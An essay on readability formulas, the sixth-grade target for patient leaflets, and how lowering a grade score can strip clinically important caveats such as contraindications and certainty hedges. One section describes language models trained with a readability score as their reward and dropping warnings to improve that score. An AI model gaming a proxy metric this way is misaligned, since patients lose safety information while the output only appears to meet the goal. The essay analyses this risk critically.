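# Readability scores and the loss of clinically important caveats

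## Readability formulas and the sixth-grade target in health writing

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is to read from countable features, mainly the length of its sentences and words. The resulting readability score is often a US school grade, so a score of 6 means that a sixth-grader, aged 11 or 12, should be able to read the text. US medical organisations advise clinicians and health writers to keep patient leaflets at about that level. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models can rewrite existing leaflets to reach it.

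Health writers have good reason to aim for a sixth-grade reading level, because many adults cannot use health information in the form they usually receive. But health information also contains caveats, which are the exceptions, warnings, conditions and degrees of uncertainty that limit advice. Caveats add words, some of them long, and a formula that counts words and syllables cannot distinguish a necessary warning from padding. Critics of the grade target therefore worry that writers seeking a lower score will cut information patients need.

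### The Flesch–Kincaid grade level

Health researchers most often use the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 5.85 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about grade 8. Cutting the average sentence to 10 words, without changing the vocabulary, lowers it to grade 6.

The formula comes from the US Navy. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, wanted to match training manuals to the enlisted personnel who had to read them, whose average reading ability lay between the ninth and tenth grades. They gave 531 of these personnel a standard reading test, which placed each person at a school grade. Each person then took a cloze test, which involved filling in the blanks in nine of 18 passages from the manuals after the researchers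 had removed every fifth word. A passage counted as grade 9, for example, if half of the people who read at grade 9 filled in at least 35% of its blanks correctly, a score that earlier research had found comparable to about 75% on a multiple-choice test. The researchers then used multiple regression to find the numbers in the formula, which are the weights for sentence length and syllable count that best predicted the grades of the 18 passages.

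Kincaid and colleagues described readability formulas in general as accurate only to within one grade level, but in their own data the new formula was off by more than that on 13 of the 18 passages. A passage on when to salute had a tested difficulty of grade 5.8 but scored 9.3, and one on the construction of rope tested at 16.1 but scored 11.8.

Kincaid and colleagues described their formula as "specifically for Navy use". It gave grades at least one level lower than the older formulas did. They attributed this partly to the readers' familiarity with Navy vocabulary. Patients seldom know medical vocabulary that well, so a formula calibrated on sailors and their manuals may make a medical leaflet look easier than patients find it.

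Readability formulas began as tools for predicting how well people would understand existing text, as Duffy and U'Ren (1982) point out in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*. Short words and sentences can predict understanding without producing it. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that this is because a conscientious writer who chooses simple words also organises the material well and supplies examples. Someone who only shortens the words and sentences gets the same score without making those other improvements. In Duffy and U'Ren's own experiments, Navy recruits understood passages hardly any better after a rewrite that lowered the grade by six levels. Kincaid and colleagues expected people to use their formulas while drafting, but they also noticed that when a formula counts sentence length, a writer can improve the score by simply cutting sentences in two.

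Several other formulas are common in health research. SMOG (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook) relates the number of words with three or more syllables to the number of sentences. According to *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information*, it is the only formula whose grade assumes complete comprehension. *Improving readability of layperson abstracts and summaries in oncology* describes the Gunning Fog index as combining sentence length with a count of words with three or more syllables. Instead of syllables, the Dale–Chall formula uses the share of words that are not on a list of familiar words. These formulas can therefore give the same leaflet different grades, though none of them evaluates its content.

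### Health literacy and the sixth-grade recommendation

The target grew out of research on health literacy. The Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion's *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*, part of the US government's ten-year health plan, defines personal health literacy as the degree to which people can find, understand and use information and services to make health decisions for themselves and others. It defines organisational health literacy as the degree to which institutions enable people to do this, which makes whoever writes a leaflet partly responsible for whether people can understand and use it.

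Estimates of how many adults struggle with health information depend heavily on the measure. *Health literacy and patient safety* (Weiss, 2007), a manual for clinicians from the American Medical Association (AMA) and its foundation, describes a 2003 national survey that set Americans practical tasks with health documents. In that survey, 36% had only basic skills or less, and the 14% in the lowest group could do little more than find the date on an appointment slip. Similarly, HealthDay's *Limited Health Literacy Common in Middle-Aged Primary Care Patients* (2026) reported that 13.2% of 942 such patients in Chicago had low health literacy and another 19.3% had marginal skills. General reading ability has declined. The National Center for Education Statistics' *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) put 28% of working-age adults at the lowest level or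 below in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. Questionnaires can give much higher numbers, as in *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany* (Jordan and Löbl, 2026), which classed about 81% of German adults as having lower health literacy. For the United States, about a third of adults is a reasonable working figure.

The sixth-grade target is based on measurements of how well patients read. *The gap between patient reading comprehension* (1990) found that patients at public clinics read on average at a mid-sixth-grade level, while most of the materials it examined required a reading level of grade 11 to 14. Weiss's manual, which contains the AMA's advice to write "at or below the 6th-grade level", gives a similar rationale. The average American adult reads at about the eighth-grade level and the average enrollee in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, at the fifth,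 so a text at fifth or sixth grade should suit most of them. The Medicaid average comes from a study of 402 enrollees, according to *Readability and Health Literacy Scores for ChatGPT-Generated Dermatology Public Education Materials*.

The other authority that health researchers usually cite for the target is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, but its recommended grade level has risen. In 2008, *How to Write Easy-to-Read Health Materials*, guidance from the NIH's patient website MedlinePlus, recommended a fourth- to sixth-grade level. By 2012 it recommended sixth to seventh grade, and a later version recommends seventh or eighth. Australian guidelines recommend grade 8 or lower, according to *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality*. *Recommended characteristics and processes for writing lay summaries of healthcare evidence* reviewed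 80 guides to writing lay summaries of research and found 24 that specified a reading level, most often in grades 9 to 12. Only one chose grade 6. The sixth-grade target is thus one of several conventions, and it is based on average reading ability, which does not indicate how much information a patient can safely go without.

### Scores in law and contracts

In several settings, the law requires a minimum readability score. Duffy and U'Ren report that by 1979, two thirds of the states that required clear writing in consumer regulations had specified a readability score as the test. Insurance law still uses such scores. The West Virginia Code's *Minimum policy language simplification standards* bar insurers from issuing most life, accident and sickness policies unless the text scores at least 40 on the Flesch reading ease test, where higher scores mean easier text and 40 corresponds to college-level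 reading. The NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a chart from the national association of state insurance regulators, lists such rules by state.

Medicaid programmes set a lower grade. AHCCCS's *Contractor Website and Member Information*, from Arizona's Medicaid agency, requires contractors to "make every effort" to keep members' information at sixth grade on the Flesch–Kincaid scale. The California Department of Health Care Services requires health education materials to be at or below sixth grade but lets health plans choose the formula. The Oregon Health Authority's *Material Requirements* also set grade 6 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, and the agency's *Readability scoring guide* narrows this to a score between 6.0 and 6.9, preferably calculated in Microsoft Word. This range excludes a score of 7.0, although the formula's developers trusted it only to within one grade.

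Some of these rules make allowances for accuracy. Louisiana's contract terms, which Louisiana Healthcare Connections' *Written Materials Guidelines* reproduce, set a ceiling of 6.9 but take into account the need to include and explain technical terms. Oregon leaves the names of conditions and medications out of the count. This removes the penalty for writing "lisinopril", but the rest of a sentence explaining who should not take the drug still counts.

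### The case for plain language

Most patient materials are far harder to read than guidelines recommend. Rooney, Santiago and colleagues scored 2,585 patient education materials that leading medical journals published between 1998 and 2018. The average reading grade was between 11.2 and 13.8, depending on the formula, and only 54 (2.1%) met the sixth-grade recommendation. Weiss estimates that most people with basic health literacy, the second-lowest level, would have difficulty with a typical handout. Including every caveat in a leaflet may therefore protect these readers no better than omitting them all.

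An Air Force study cited by Kincaid and colleagues traced many costly errors to difficult instruction manuals, and it contributed to the Navy's interest in readability. In medicine, *Health literacy*, a 2005 review for family doctors that also recommends sixth grade or lower, links inadequate health literacy to trouble following instructions and taking medication properly. Patients with inadequate skills are also more likely to be hospitalized. These are associations, and poverty and poor health explain part of them, but the Chicago patients with low health literacy did worse on health management tasks even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and number of chronic conditions.

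*The Readability Study* finds convincing evidence that the elements of good design, taken together, improve comprehension and health-related skills. These elements include layout, pictures and a clear order as well as simple wording, so the evidence supports plain language as a whole but doesn't show how much the grade level contributes. Pictures alone can make a large difference. In one study that Weiss cites, patients who received wound care instructions with cartoons answered 46% of questions correctly three days later, compared with 6% for those who received only text.

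Plain writing also requires leaving things out. Weiss tells clinicians to limit a handout to one or two objectives and to what patients "really need to know", and a reader who gives up halfway through a long leaflet misses the rest anyway. Choosing what to omit is difficult. Weiss's manual illustrates the method with a handout on strep throat, which shrinks from 274 words at tenth-grade level to 43 words at sixth-grade level. The short version improves on the original by opening with what to do and adding how often to take the pills. It keeps the instruction to finish all ten days, but drops the sentence telling patients with a penicillin allergy that they can take another medicine. It also warns that stopping early "can result in serious heart problems" but omits that these are uncommon. Leaving out the allergy sentence may do no harm when a doctor has already asked about allergies, but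 it might when a patient finds the handout online. The same kind of formula graded both versions, and it does not measure whether the allergy information is included.

In the manual, Weiss warns that the Flesch–Kincaid score takes no account of content or vocabulary, and that a computer will assign a grade even to strings of the letter x. Weiss and MedlinePlus both advise writers to test their materials on real readers, and Weiss suggests asking those readers to explain what the text tells them to do.

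### Language models and the argument against the score

Testing a leaflet with readers takes time. Rewriting one by hand did too, but language models have removed most of that time. A clinic can now paste a leaflet into a chatbot, ask for sixth-grade English and have a new version in seconds. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, searched the literature from 2019 onward and found 31 studies of models doing this, none of them from before 2023. In one study, GPT-4 rewrote 124 texts on cleft lip and palate with grade 6 as the target. Across the studies, the models generally lowered the grade-level scores, but they often missed the exact grade and often made the content less accurate. No research team in the 31 studies asked lay readers whether they understood the result. Many patients now skip the leaflet and ask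 a model themselves. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 22% of Americans get health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes.

Krenn and colleagues call readability formulas "structural proxies". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure directly, in this case a patient's understanding. Proxies are most reliable when nobody is trying to influence them, but a writer with a target grade is trying to change the score. *Assessing the Readability and Quality of Web-Based Resources on Exercise Stress Testing* warns, for example, that avoiding vital terminology to lower the grade may make a text less accurate. The pressure to reach a target can become stronger when developers build the score into a model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the model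 to produce more outputs like those with high rewards. A readability score is a convenient reward because a program can compute it instantly for millions of texts.

The argument that this pursuit costs patients information they need has six premises:

1. A readability score does not register the content of a text, so the loss of a warning does not count against it.
2. Caveats tend to raise the grade, because they add long words and lengthen sentences.
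3. A lower grade does not ensure that readers understand more.
4. Writers and language models that aim for a lower grade drop caveats, including some that would change what a patient reasonably does.
5. Training a model with the score as its reward strengthens this tendency.
6. The people and models who usually judge the rewritten texts do not notice what is missing.

The first premise follows from the formulas. The other five are empirical claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. For instance, if lower grade levels reliably improved understanding, losing some caveats might be acceptable. If reviewers reliably caught omissions, a clinic could let a model optimize the score and repair the text afterwards.

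## What makes a caveat clinically important

A caveat is clinically important if removing it could change what a patient or clinician reasonably does. It meets this removal test if a sensible reader might act differently when the caveat alone is deleted, for instance by taking a drug that is dangerous for them. The worry about simpler texts concerns these caveats. Leaflets also contain many qualifications that no patient would miss, and cutting those helps readers.

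Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics of simplification*, used a similar test on radiology reports that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten at a seventh-grade level. They counted a rewrite as potentially changing a patient's management if it affected the need for follow-up, changed whether or how to operate or treat, or led to a different decision about care. The removal test is slightly broader because it also covers decisions patients make on their own, such as whether to call an ambulance.

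### Kinds of caveat

Most clinically important caveats belong to one of six kinds:

| Kind | Example | Possible result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication (a reason not to use a treatment) | "Do not take penicillin if you are allergic to it." | A reader with the allergy takes the drug. |
| Condition on an instruction | "Drive again only when you can make an emergency stop without pain." | A patient drives too soon after an operation. |
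| Sign that calls for urgent care | "Call an ambulance if you have trouble breathing." | A patient waits for the next appointment. |
| Unresolved diagnosis | "The scan cannot show whether the lump is cancer." | A patient skips the follow-up scan. |
| Limit on whom the evidence covers | "Most people in the studies had severe psoriasis." | Someone with mild psoriasis expects the same benefit. |
| Certainty of the evidence | "The drug probably has fewer serious side effects." | A patient treats a likely advantage as an established one. |

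The psoriasis example comes from *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022). Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a medical question. Pitcher and colleagues also note in their sample text that the findings cover at most six months of treatment, which matters to anyone who expects to take a medicine for years. Rewriting a report can also easily remove the fact that a diagnosis is unresolved, for example by leaving out that a liver lesion could be a metastasis.

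The same kind of caveat can be important in one leaflet and not in another. For example, a warning about pregnancy is essential in a leaflet on acne drugs but useless in one on prostate surgery.

### Disclaimers, legal text and empty hedges

A disclaimer is a general notice, such as "this is not medical advice", that does not depend on the content it accompanies. It may make some readers more cautious overall, but it does not help them decide which advice to doubt. Removing disclaimers from a chatbot's answers therefore does not count as dropping a caveat in the sense used here, and a chatbot may drop several caveats even if it prints a disclaimer under every answer.

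Defensive legal text is harder to classify because it often describes real risks, even though institutions write it to protect themselves. A consent form that lists 40 complications may include the one that would change a patient's mind. The reason a sentence was included doesn't affect the removal test, so each item on the form has to be tested separately.

Hedges are words that signal how certain a claim is, such as "may" or "probably". Some express a doubt that nobody has, as in "Drinking water may help with thirst", where deleting "may" makes the sentence more accurate. Piling up hedges can also obscure the message. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of people who produce and use systematic reviews, in which 45% to 50% rejected two statements that used several qualifiers to describe a small and possibly unimportant effect. Respondents commented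 that so many qualifiers could confuse readers, and the team deleted the statements from its list.

### Hedges that carry a coded meaning

The list that Santesso and colleagues were compiling gives other hedges a fixed meaning. It belongs to GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how far to trust a body of evidence. According to Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, GRADE has four levels of certainty, and reviewers choose among them by considering five possible weaknesses:

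- risk of bias, from flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency between the studies' results
- indirectness, when the studies involved different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question
- imprecision, usually because there are too few data
- publication bias, when some results never appeared in print

The table below shows the GRADE level definitions from a recent review, *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, and the wording that Santesso and colleagues recommend for a treatment with a moderate effect.

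| Certainty | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate. | X reduces the outcome. |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could differ substantially. | X probably reduces the outcome. |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different. | X may reduce the outcome. |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different. | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on the outcome. |

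In this code, a statement without a hedge signals high certainty. Deleting "may" from "X may reduce falls" leaves "X reduces falls", which raises the stated certainty by two levels, from low to high. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a review of waiving fees for cataract surgery. Uptake was 1.94 times as high without the fees, but the certainty was low because the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.14 to 3.31 and the evidence was partly indirect. A reader who is told only that waiving fees increases uptake will think the matter is settled.

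A single sentence can contain two levels of certainty. A sample summary in Cochrane's guidance says that tocilizumab, a drug for COVID-19, "reduces" the number of people who die within 28 days and "probably" results in fewer serious unwanted effects than a placebo. Without "probably", the claim about safety would look as well supported as the claim about deaths. This word is especially important in these summaries because Pitcher and colleagues tell writers not to use phrases such as "moderate-certainty evidence", which readers find difficult. A later part of the summary explains the limitations of the evidence, but the guidance warns that some people will read only the key messages at the top. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, which sets reporting standards for systematic reviews, recommends that authors communicate certainty wherever they report results.

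One objection is that patients do not know what level of certainty each word is meant to convey. Pitcher and colleagues concede that "probably" and "may" mean different things to different people, and that "may" can be translated into French in at least three ways. Some respondents to the GRADE survey pointed out that readers could take "may" as "may or may not".

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel randomized trials in the United States and Norway, in which adults read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summaries described the uncertainty of the findings in plain language, in GRADE's wording or not at all. In the United States, 37% of those who read the plain version correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 33% for the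 GRADE version and 21% for the version that didn't describe the uncertainty. In Norway the figures were 53%, 42% and 42%. Most American readers missed the uncertainty even when the summary described it, but more missed it when the summary left it out.

Such statements can also affect what people do. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which readers tended to assume that evidence was good unless told otherwise. Readers who were told the evidence was poor trusted it less, thought the intervention less effective and were less likely to adopt it. A statement about certainty can therefore pass the removal test, although a one-word hedge may convey it weakly.

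Plain language can still convey how certain the evidence is. StatsChat (2014), a New Zealand statistics blog, quotes a randomized trial in which Cochrane compared a new format for its plain language summaries with the old one. With the new format, 53% of participants understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% for the old format. The improvement did not depend on education.

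### The duty to disclose material risks

Courts have faced a similar question about what doctors must tell patients. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). An obstetrician had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes that she had a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders become stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician testified that she withheld this information because most women told of the risk would request a caesarean section, which she considered contrary to their interests. Her testimony shows that the risk was important by the removal test. The court held that she should have disclosed it.

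Under the court's rule, doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that patients know about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court rejected the view that doctors should decide whether to mention a risk purely on professional judgment, because patients may weigh a risk for nonmedical reasons.

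This standard can include risks that the removal test would leave out, since patients can attach significance to a risk and still accept the treatment. However, it applies only to the risks of treatments, which is narrower than everything a leaflet might contain. A leaflet's author also does not know the individual reader, and can only ask what a reasonable person in the reader's position would want to know.

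The UK Supreme Court's judgment does not support listing everything. The court described the doctor's role as a dialogue that works only if the patient can understand the information, and said that "bombarding" a patient with technical information does not fulfil the doctor's duty. Patients may also decline to hear about risks. In response to the objection that its rule would encourage defensive practice and litigation, the court said that patients may be less inclined to sue if they know the outcome is uncertain and take responsibility for the choice.

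### Hard cases

Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a million. Guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them to disclose a possible serious adverse outcome even if it is very unlikely. The Supreme Court said that whether a risk is material depends on its probability and also on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how important the benefits are and what the alternatives are. A patient might reasonably refuse the drug because of the reaction if it treats mild acne and a safer cream exists, but hardly anyone would if it were the only cure for a deadly infection. Even then, the leaflet should describe the reaction's first symptoms if stopping the drug early could save the patient.

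"Ask your doctor" can be a caveat or a disclaimer. "Ask your doctor before taking this if you use blood thinners" is a caveat because, without it, some patients on blood thinners would take the drug without checking. "Ask your doctor if you have any questions" is a disclaimer that could appear in any leaflet, and most patients with questions would ask anyway.

If a warning applies to one reader in a thousand, a leaflet that reaches 50,000 people will reach about 50 who need it. The warning can look expendable to a writer who imagines an average reader, so the removal test has to be based on what those 50 would do without it. The same reasoning could justify warnings about many other rare conditions, but a leaflet that covered them all would be unusable. The writer then has to compare the severity of each harm and ask whether anyone else is likely to prevent it. A pharmacist who checks every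 prescription for a dangerous interaction provides some protection, but someone who buys the drug in a supermarket may have only the leaflet.

Incidental findings, which a scan reveals by chance, can alarm patients. If the finding is a small lung nodule that needs another scan in a year, removing any mention of it could lead the patient to miss that scan, so the mention passes the test however frightening it is. The court allows doctors to withhold a risk if disclosure would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", but describes this as a limited exception that doctors must not use to steer a patient's choice.

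A mention of a harmless cyst that needs no follow-up fails the removal test, since the patient has nothing to do about it. Failing the test does not justify deleting the mention. Lee and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know about their own health even when they have no decision to make. The test therefore identifies the minimum to include, and writers can owe their readers more. If the report does mention the cyst, the words "harmless and needs no treatment" become clinically important, because without them a worried patient might reasonably seek an unnecessary appointment.

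### The case for leaving things out

Extra information can make decisions worse even when it is all true. In *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*, Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett conclude from research on decision-making that people can use only a limited number of variables at once, although they often ask for more information when given the choice. A leaflet based on what patients ask for may therefore be too long for them to use.

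Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) tested this in three experiments, published in full as *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007). They asked 303 adults of working age to choose between hospitals and answer questions about the information they had seen. In the first experiment, people who received less information understood the important figures on cost and quality better and were more likely to choose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, making only the more important measure easier to evaluate also led to better choices. In the third, people understood more when higher numbers meant better quality. The results were particularly strong among people with weaker number skills.

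In *A demonstration of "less can be more" in risk graphics*, Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2010) found a similar effect with information about breast cancer treatment. They asked 832 women aged 40 to 74 to imagine choosing whether to add chemotherapy to hormonal therapy. Some saw a chart of survival, the extra survival from treatment, deaths from cancer and deaths from other causes, while others saw only the survival figures. Of the women who saw the shorter chart, 63% correctly reported the chance of survival with both treatments, compared with 50% of those who saw the full chart.

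The shorter chart also reduced interest in chemotherapy, from 50% to 43%, and a replication with 714 women again found less interest. This complicates the removal test, because the researchers describe the removed mortality figures as redundant, since anyone who knows how many women survive can work out how many die, though not what they die of. A change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a text has lost something important. The definition depends on what a patient would reasonably do. The women could have worked out the same totals from either chart, so an effect of layout on their choices is weak evidence of a missing caveat.

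Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, showed 414 people in the Netherlands a table with 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals. The amount of information had only a slight effect on comprehension and none on which hospital people chose. The choice may have been too easy to reveal an effect, because one hospital was at least as good as the others on every measure that counted. Participants also read well and could look at the table while answering. Still, the study shows that shortening a text does not automatically help, and that readers' age and literacy can matter more than its length.

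None of these experiments removed a contraindication or a sign that calls for urgent care. They support cutting information that contributes little to the choice, but not cutting information just because it makes a sentence long.

### Completeness relative to a decision

A text is complete to the extent that it contains the information its reader needs. The simplest way to estimate completeness is to measure how much of the source survives in the rewritten version, but this estimate can be too low or too high. It would be too low for the shorter breast cancer chart, which left out figures even though a larger share of the women who saw it answered correctly. It would be too high when the source itself lacks a necessary caveat. *Beyond statistical significance* examined 139 cases in which Cochrane reviewers emphasized a difference that was not statistically significant. In 26.6% of them, the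 reviewers made an absolute claim that one treatment was more beneficial or harmful, without acknowledging the statistical uncertainty. A summary could reproduce such a claim perfectly and still mislead a patient choosing between the treatments.

Whether a text is complete therefore depends on the decision it will be used to make. The writer first identifies that decision, then works out which caveats could change it and checks that they are present. Pitcher and colleagues recommend something close to this when they tell authors to choose results by how much they matter to the people making the decision, even when there is little data or the findings are disappointing, and to involve people who might use the summary. Anyone designing an instrument to score completeness also has to decide whose needs count. Someone with mild psoriasis who is considering a drug needs to know that most participants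 in the study had severe disease. A patient who has already started treatment and wants to know how to inject the drug doesn't need that information, but does need to be told what to do after a missed dose.

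## How a readability formula scores a caveat

The Flesch–Kincaid formula adds a term for average sentence length to a term for average word length. Deleting a sentence can raise or lower either average, depending on how that sentence compares with the rest of the text.

### What a deletion does to the grade

Suppose a text has W words in S sentences, and averages L words per sentence and M syllables per word. A writer deletes one sentence of w words, which average m syllables each. That leaves W − w words in S − 1 sentences, and subtracting the new averages from the old ones gives:

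Fall in words per sentence = (w − L) ÷ (S − 1)

Fall in syllables per word = w × (m − M) ÷ (W − w)

The fall in the grade is 0.39 times the first quantity plus 11.8 times the second. Both divisors are positive, so the sign of each quantity depends only on the bracket at the front. Deleting a sentence lowers the sentence-length term exactly when the sentence is longer than average (w > L), and the word-length term exactly when its words average more syllables than the text's (m > M). If the sentence meets both conditions, deleting it always lowers the grade. If it meets only one, the result depends on which effect is larger.

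Caveats often combine the two features that many readability formulas penalize, long sentences and long words. A bare instruction such as "Drink plenty of water" can be short, but a condition needs an extra clause beginning with "if", "unless" or "until", and writers usually attach that clause to the instruction it limits. The clause also has to identify the people it applies to, often by disease or drug, and those names tend to be long: "lisinopril" has four syllables and "anticoagulant" has six.

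Many caveats do not raise a text's grade. A text of ten sentences that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 7.96. If one of the ten is "The scan cannot show whether the lump is cancer", deleting it raises the grade by about 0.4, because the sentence is short and its words are plain. Deleting "Avoid alcohol" also raises the grade by about 0.4. Its two words are long, but removing such a short sentence increases the average sentence length enough to outweigh that. Caveats therefore raise the grade only when they are long or use technical terms, as many do.

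### The warfarin warning

The following instruction contains a typical contraindication:

"Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not take it if you have kidney disease or use an anticoagulant such as warfarin. Drink plenty of water."

The three sentences have 8, 16 and 4 words, and 9, 25 and 6 syllables. That makes 28 words and 40 syllables, so the grade is 0.39 × 9.33 + 11.8 × 1.43 − 15.59, or about 4.9. Without the warning, the two remaining sentences have 12 words and 15 syllables, and the grade is about 1.5.

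The warning meets both tests, with 16 words against an average of 9.3 and 1.56 syllables per word against 1.43. Deleting it lowers the score by 3.4 grades, about 1.3 from sentence length and 2.1 from word length. "Anticoagulant" and "warfarin" account for all of the word-length effect, because the warning's other 14 words average only 1.14 syllables, fewer than in the rest of the text.

Deleting the warning is only one way to get a low score. The table compares deletion with several replacements, and the first and last sentences are the same in every version.

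| What stands in place of the warning | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original warning | 28 | 3 | 40 | 4.91 |
| Nothing | 12 | 2 | 15 | 1.50 |
| "Do not take it if you have bad kidneys. Do not take it if you take a blood thinner." | 31 | 4 | 36 | 1.14 |
| The same, with "such as warfarin" added at the end | 34 | 4 | 41 | 1.95 |
| The same, with "warfarin" and with "kidney disease" instead of "bad kidneys" | 34 | 4 | 42 | 2.30 |
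| "Ask your doctor if you have any questions." | 20 | 3 | 26 | 2.35 |

The plainest rewording gets a lower grade than deleting the warning, even though it makes the text longer. Repeating "Do not take it if you" adds 12 one-syllable words, which bring the averages down. Even the version that keeps both "kidney disease" and "warfarin" scores slightly lower than the one that replaces the warning with an empty disclaimer. So a writer can get a low grade without dropping this warning, although dropping it takes less thought than rewording it.

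The wording with the lowest grade loses some meaning. "Bad kidneys" is one syllable shorter than "kidney disease", which lowers the grade of such a short text by 0.35. But kidney disease often causes no symptoms in its early stages, and someone who knows of it only from a blood test may not think of their kidneys as bad. "Kidney disease" is also the term a patient is likely to have heard from a doctor or seen in a letter. "Blood thinner" is a better substitute for "anticoagulant" because many patients use the phrase, though some would also count aspirin, which is not an anticoagulant. Adding "such as warfarin" raises the grade by 0.8, but it may be the most useful part of the warning because a patient can compare the word with the label on a box at home.

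The example exaggerates the temptation to delete the warning in two ways. First, the original already scores below grade 6, so a writer who only has to meet the usual target could leave it alone. The warning is at risk when a person or automated process keeps lowering the grade after the target is met. Second, the text is very short. Deleting the same warning from a 400-word leaflet that averages 10 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word lowers the grade by only 0.14, and it would take six such deletions to lower it by a full grade.

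### One-word hedges

A hedge inside a sentence affects the score differently. Deleting "may" shortens the sentence, which lowers the sentence-length term, but it also removes a one-syllable word, which raises the average number of syllables per word. In the ten-sentence text above, the sentence-length term falls by 0.039 and the word-length term rises by 0.040, so the grade stays at 7.96. If every sentence contained a "may" and a writer deleted all ten, the grade would rise to 7.99.

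The balance is so close because of the averages chosen. With 25 words per sentence, deleting one "may" would lower the grade by only about 0.015.

Deleting "may" can even raise the grade. Changing "The drug may reduce falls" to "The drug reduces falls" adds a syllable to the verb, and in the same ten-sentence text the grade rises from 7.96 to 8.04. The edit also overstates the certainty.

Longer hedges raise the grade level more. Deleting "probably", which has three syllables, lowers it by 0.16. GRADE wording uses "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty, so the formula gives writers a small reason to cut "probably" but no reason to cut "may". If rewritten texts regularly lose "may", the formula alone can't explain it, and the cause must lie in how people or models simplify.

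### Splitting sentences and dropping connectives

Splitting a sentence lowers the grade more than deleting a word does. One extra period in the ten-sentence text reduces the average sentence from 15 words to 13.6 and the grade by 0.53. The effect on a reader depends on what the period replaces, which is often a connective, a word such as "because" or "unless" that shows how two statements relate.

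"Keep taking the tablets unless you get a rash" scores a grade of 3.7 on its own. Splitting the sentence and dropping "unless" could produce "Keep taking the tablets. You may get a rash." This scores 0.6, but a patient with a rash would keep taking the drug. A safe version, "Keep taking the tablets. Stop if you get a rash", scores 0.5, almost the same as the dangerous one.

Reading researchers noticed this problem in school textbooks more than forty years ago. Davison and Kantor (1982) compared four texts written mainly for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers. Some changes, such as splitting complex sentences into their clauses and replacing vocabulary, seemed intended to satisfy a formula, and some of these made the text harder to understand. Other changes could not have been made for the score because they concerned the order of ideas or the knowledge the text assumed.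 Davison and Kantor judged the adaptations most successful when the adaptor worked as a conscientious writer instead of fitting the text to a level.

*Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) gives the example of a passage about forest fires, which explained that a tree can heal its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". The adapted version ended the sentence at "wounds" and continued, "It will grow new bark over the burned part." By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, the original sentence scores about 8.3 and the two adapted sentences about 3.3. Readers of the adapted version have to infer that growing bark is how the tree heals, which the original stated.

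Anderson and Davison (1986) show in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* that leaving out a connective can make a causal relation ambiguous. "I moved the switch. The lights went off" could mean that moving the switch turned the lights off, or that the speaker moved it because the lights had already gone off. Joining the sentences with "because" shows which event caused the other, but makes a longer sentence. In several experiments that Anderson and Davison review, readers understood such reversible causal relations better when the text included the conjunction.

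Long words also cause difficulty less directly than the formula implies. Anderson and Davison point out that many long, rare words, such as "helplessness", are easy to work out from their parts. They argue that difficult vocabulary predicts poor understanding mainly because it accompanies unfamiliar subjects. Their example is a text about an Indian wedding that contained the words "sari" and "dhoti". A test of those two words would have predicted very well which readers understood the text, because it would have separated people who knew Indian culture from those who did not. But neither word mattered much to the text, so replacing them would have helped hardly anyone. Similarly, a patient who has never heard that some drugs interact may need an explanation of the danger, which "blood thinner" by itself does not supply.

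Bruce and colleagues object that the formulas disregard most of what researchers know about reading, have a weak statistical basis, and are unsuitable for choosing a child's book or guiding a writer's revisions. On the first point, they note that an information sheet on high blood pressure may work well for a patient who has time to read it and feels able to ask questions, but badly in a rushed appointment. They also describe a picture book, *Don't Forget the Bacon*, that scores at grade 2.7 but puzzles some fourth-graders. Its words are easy, but readers have to notice when the boy is rehearsing his shopping list and when he is trying to work out where he went wrong.

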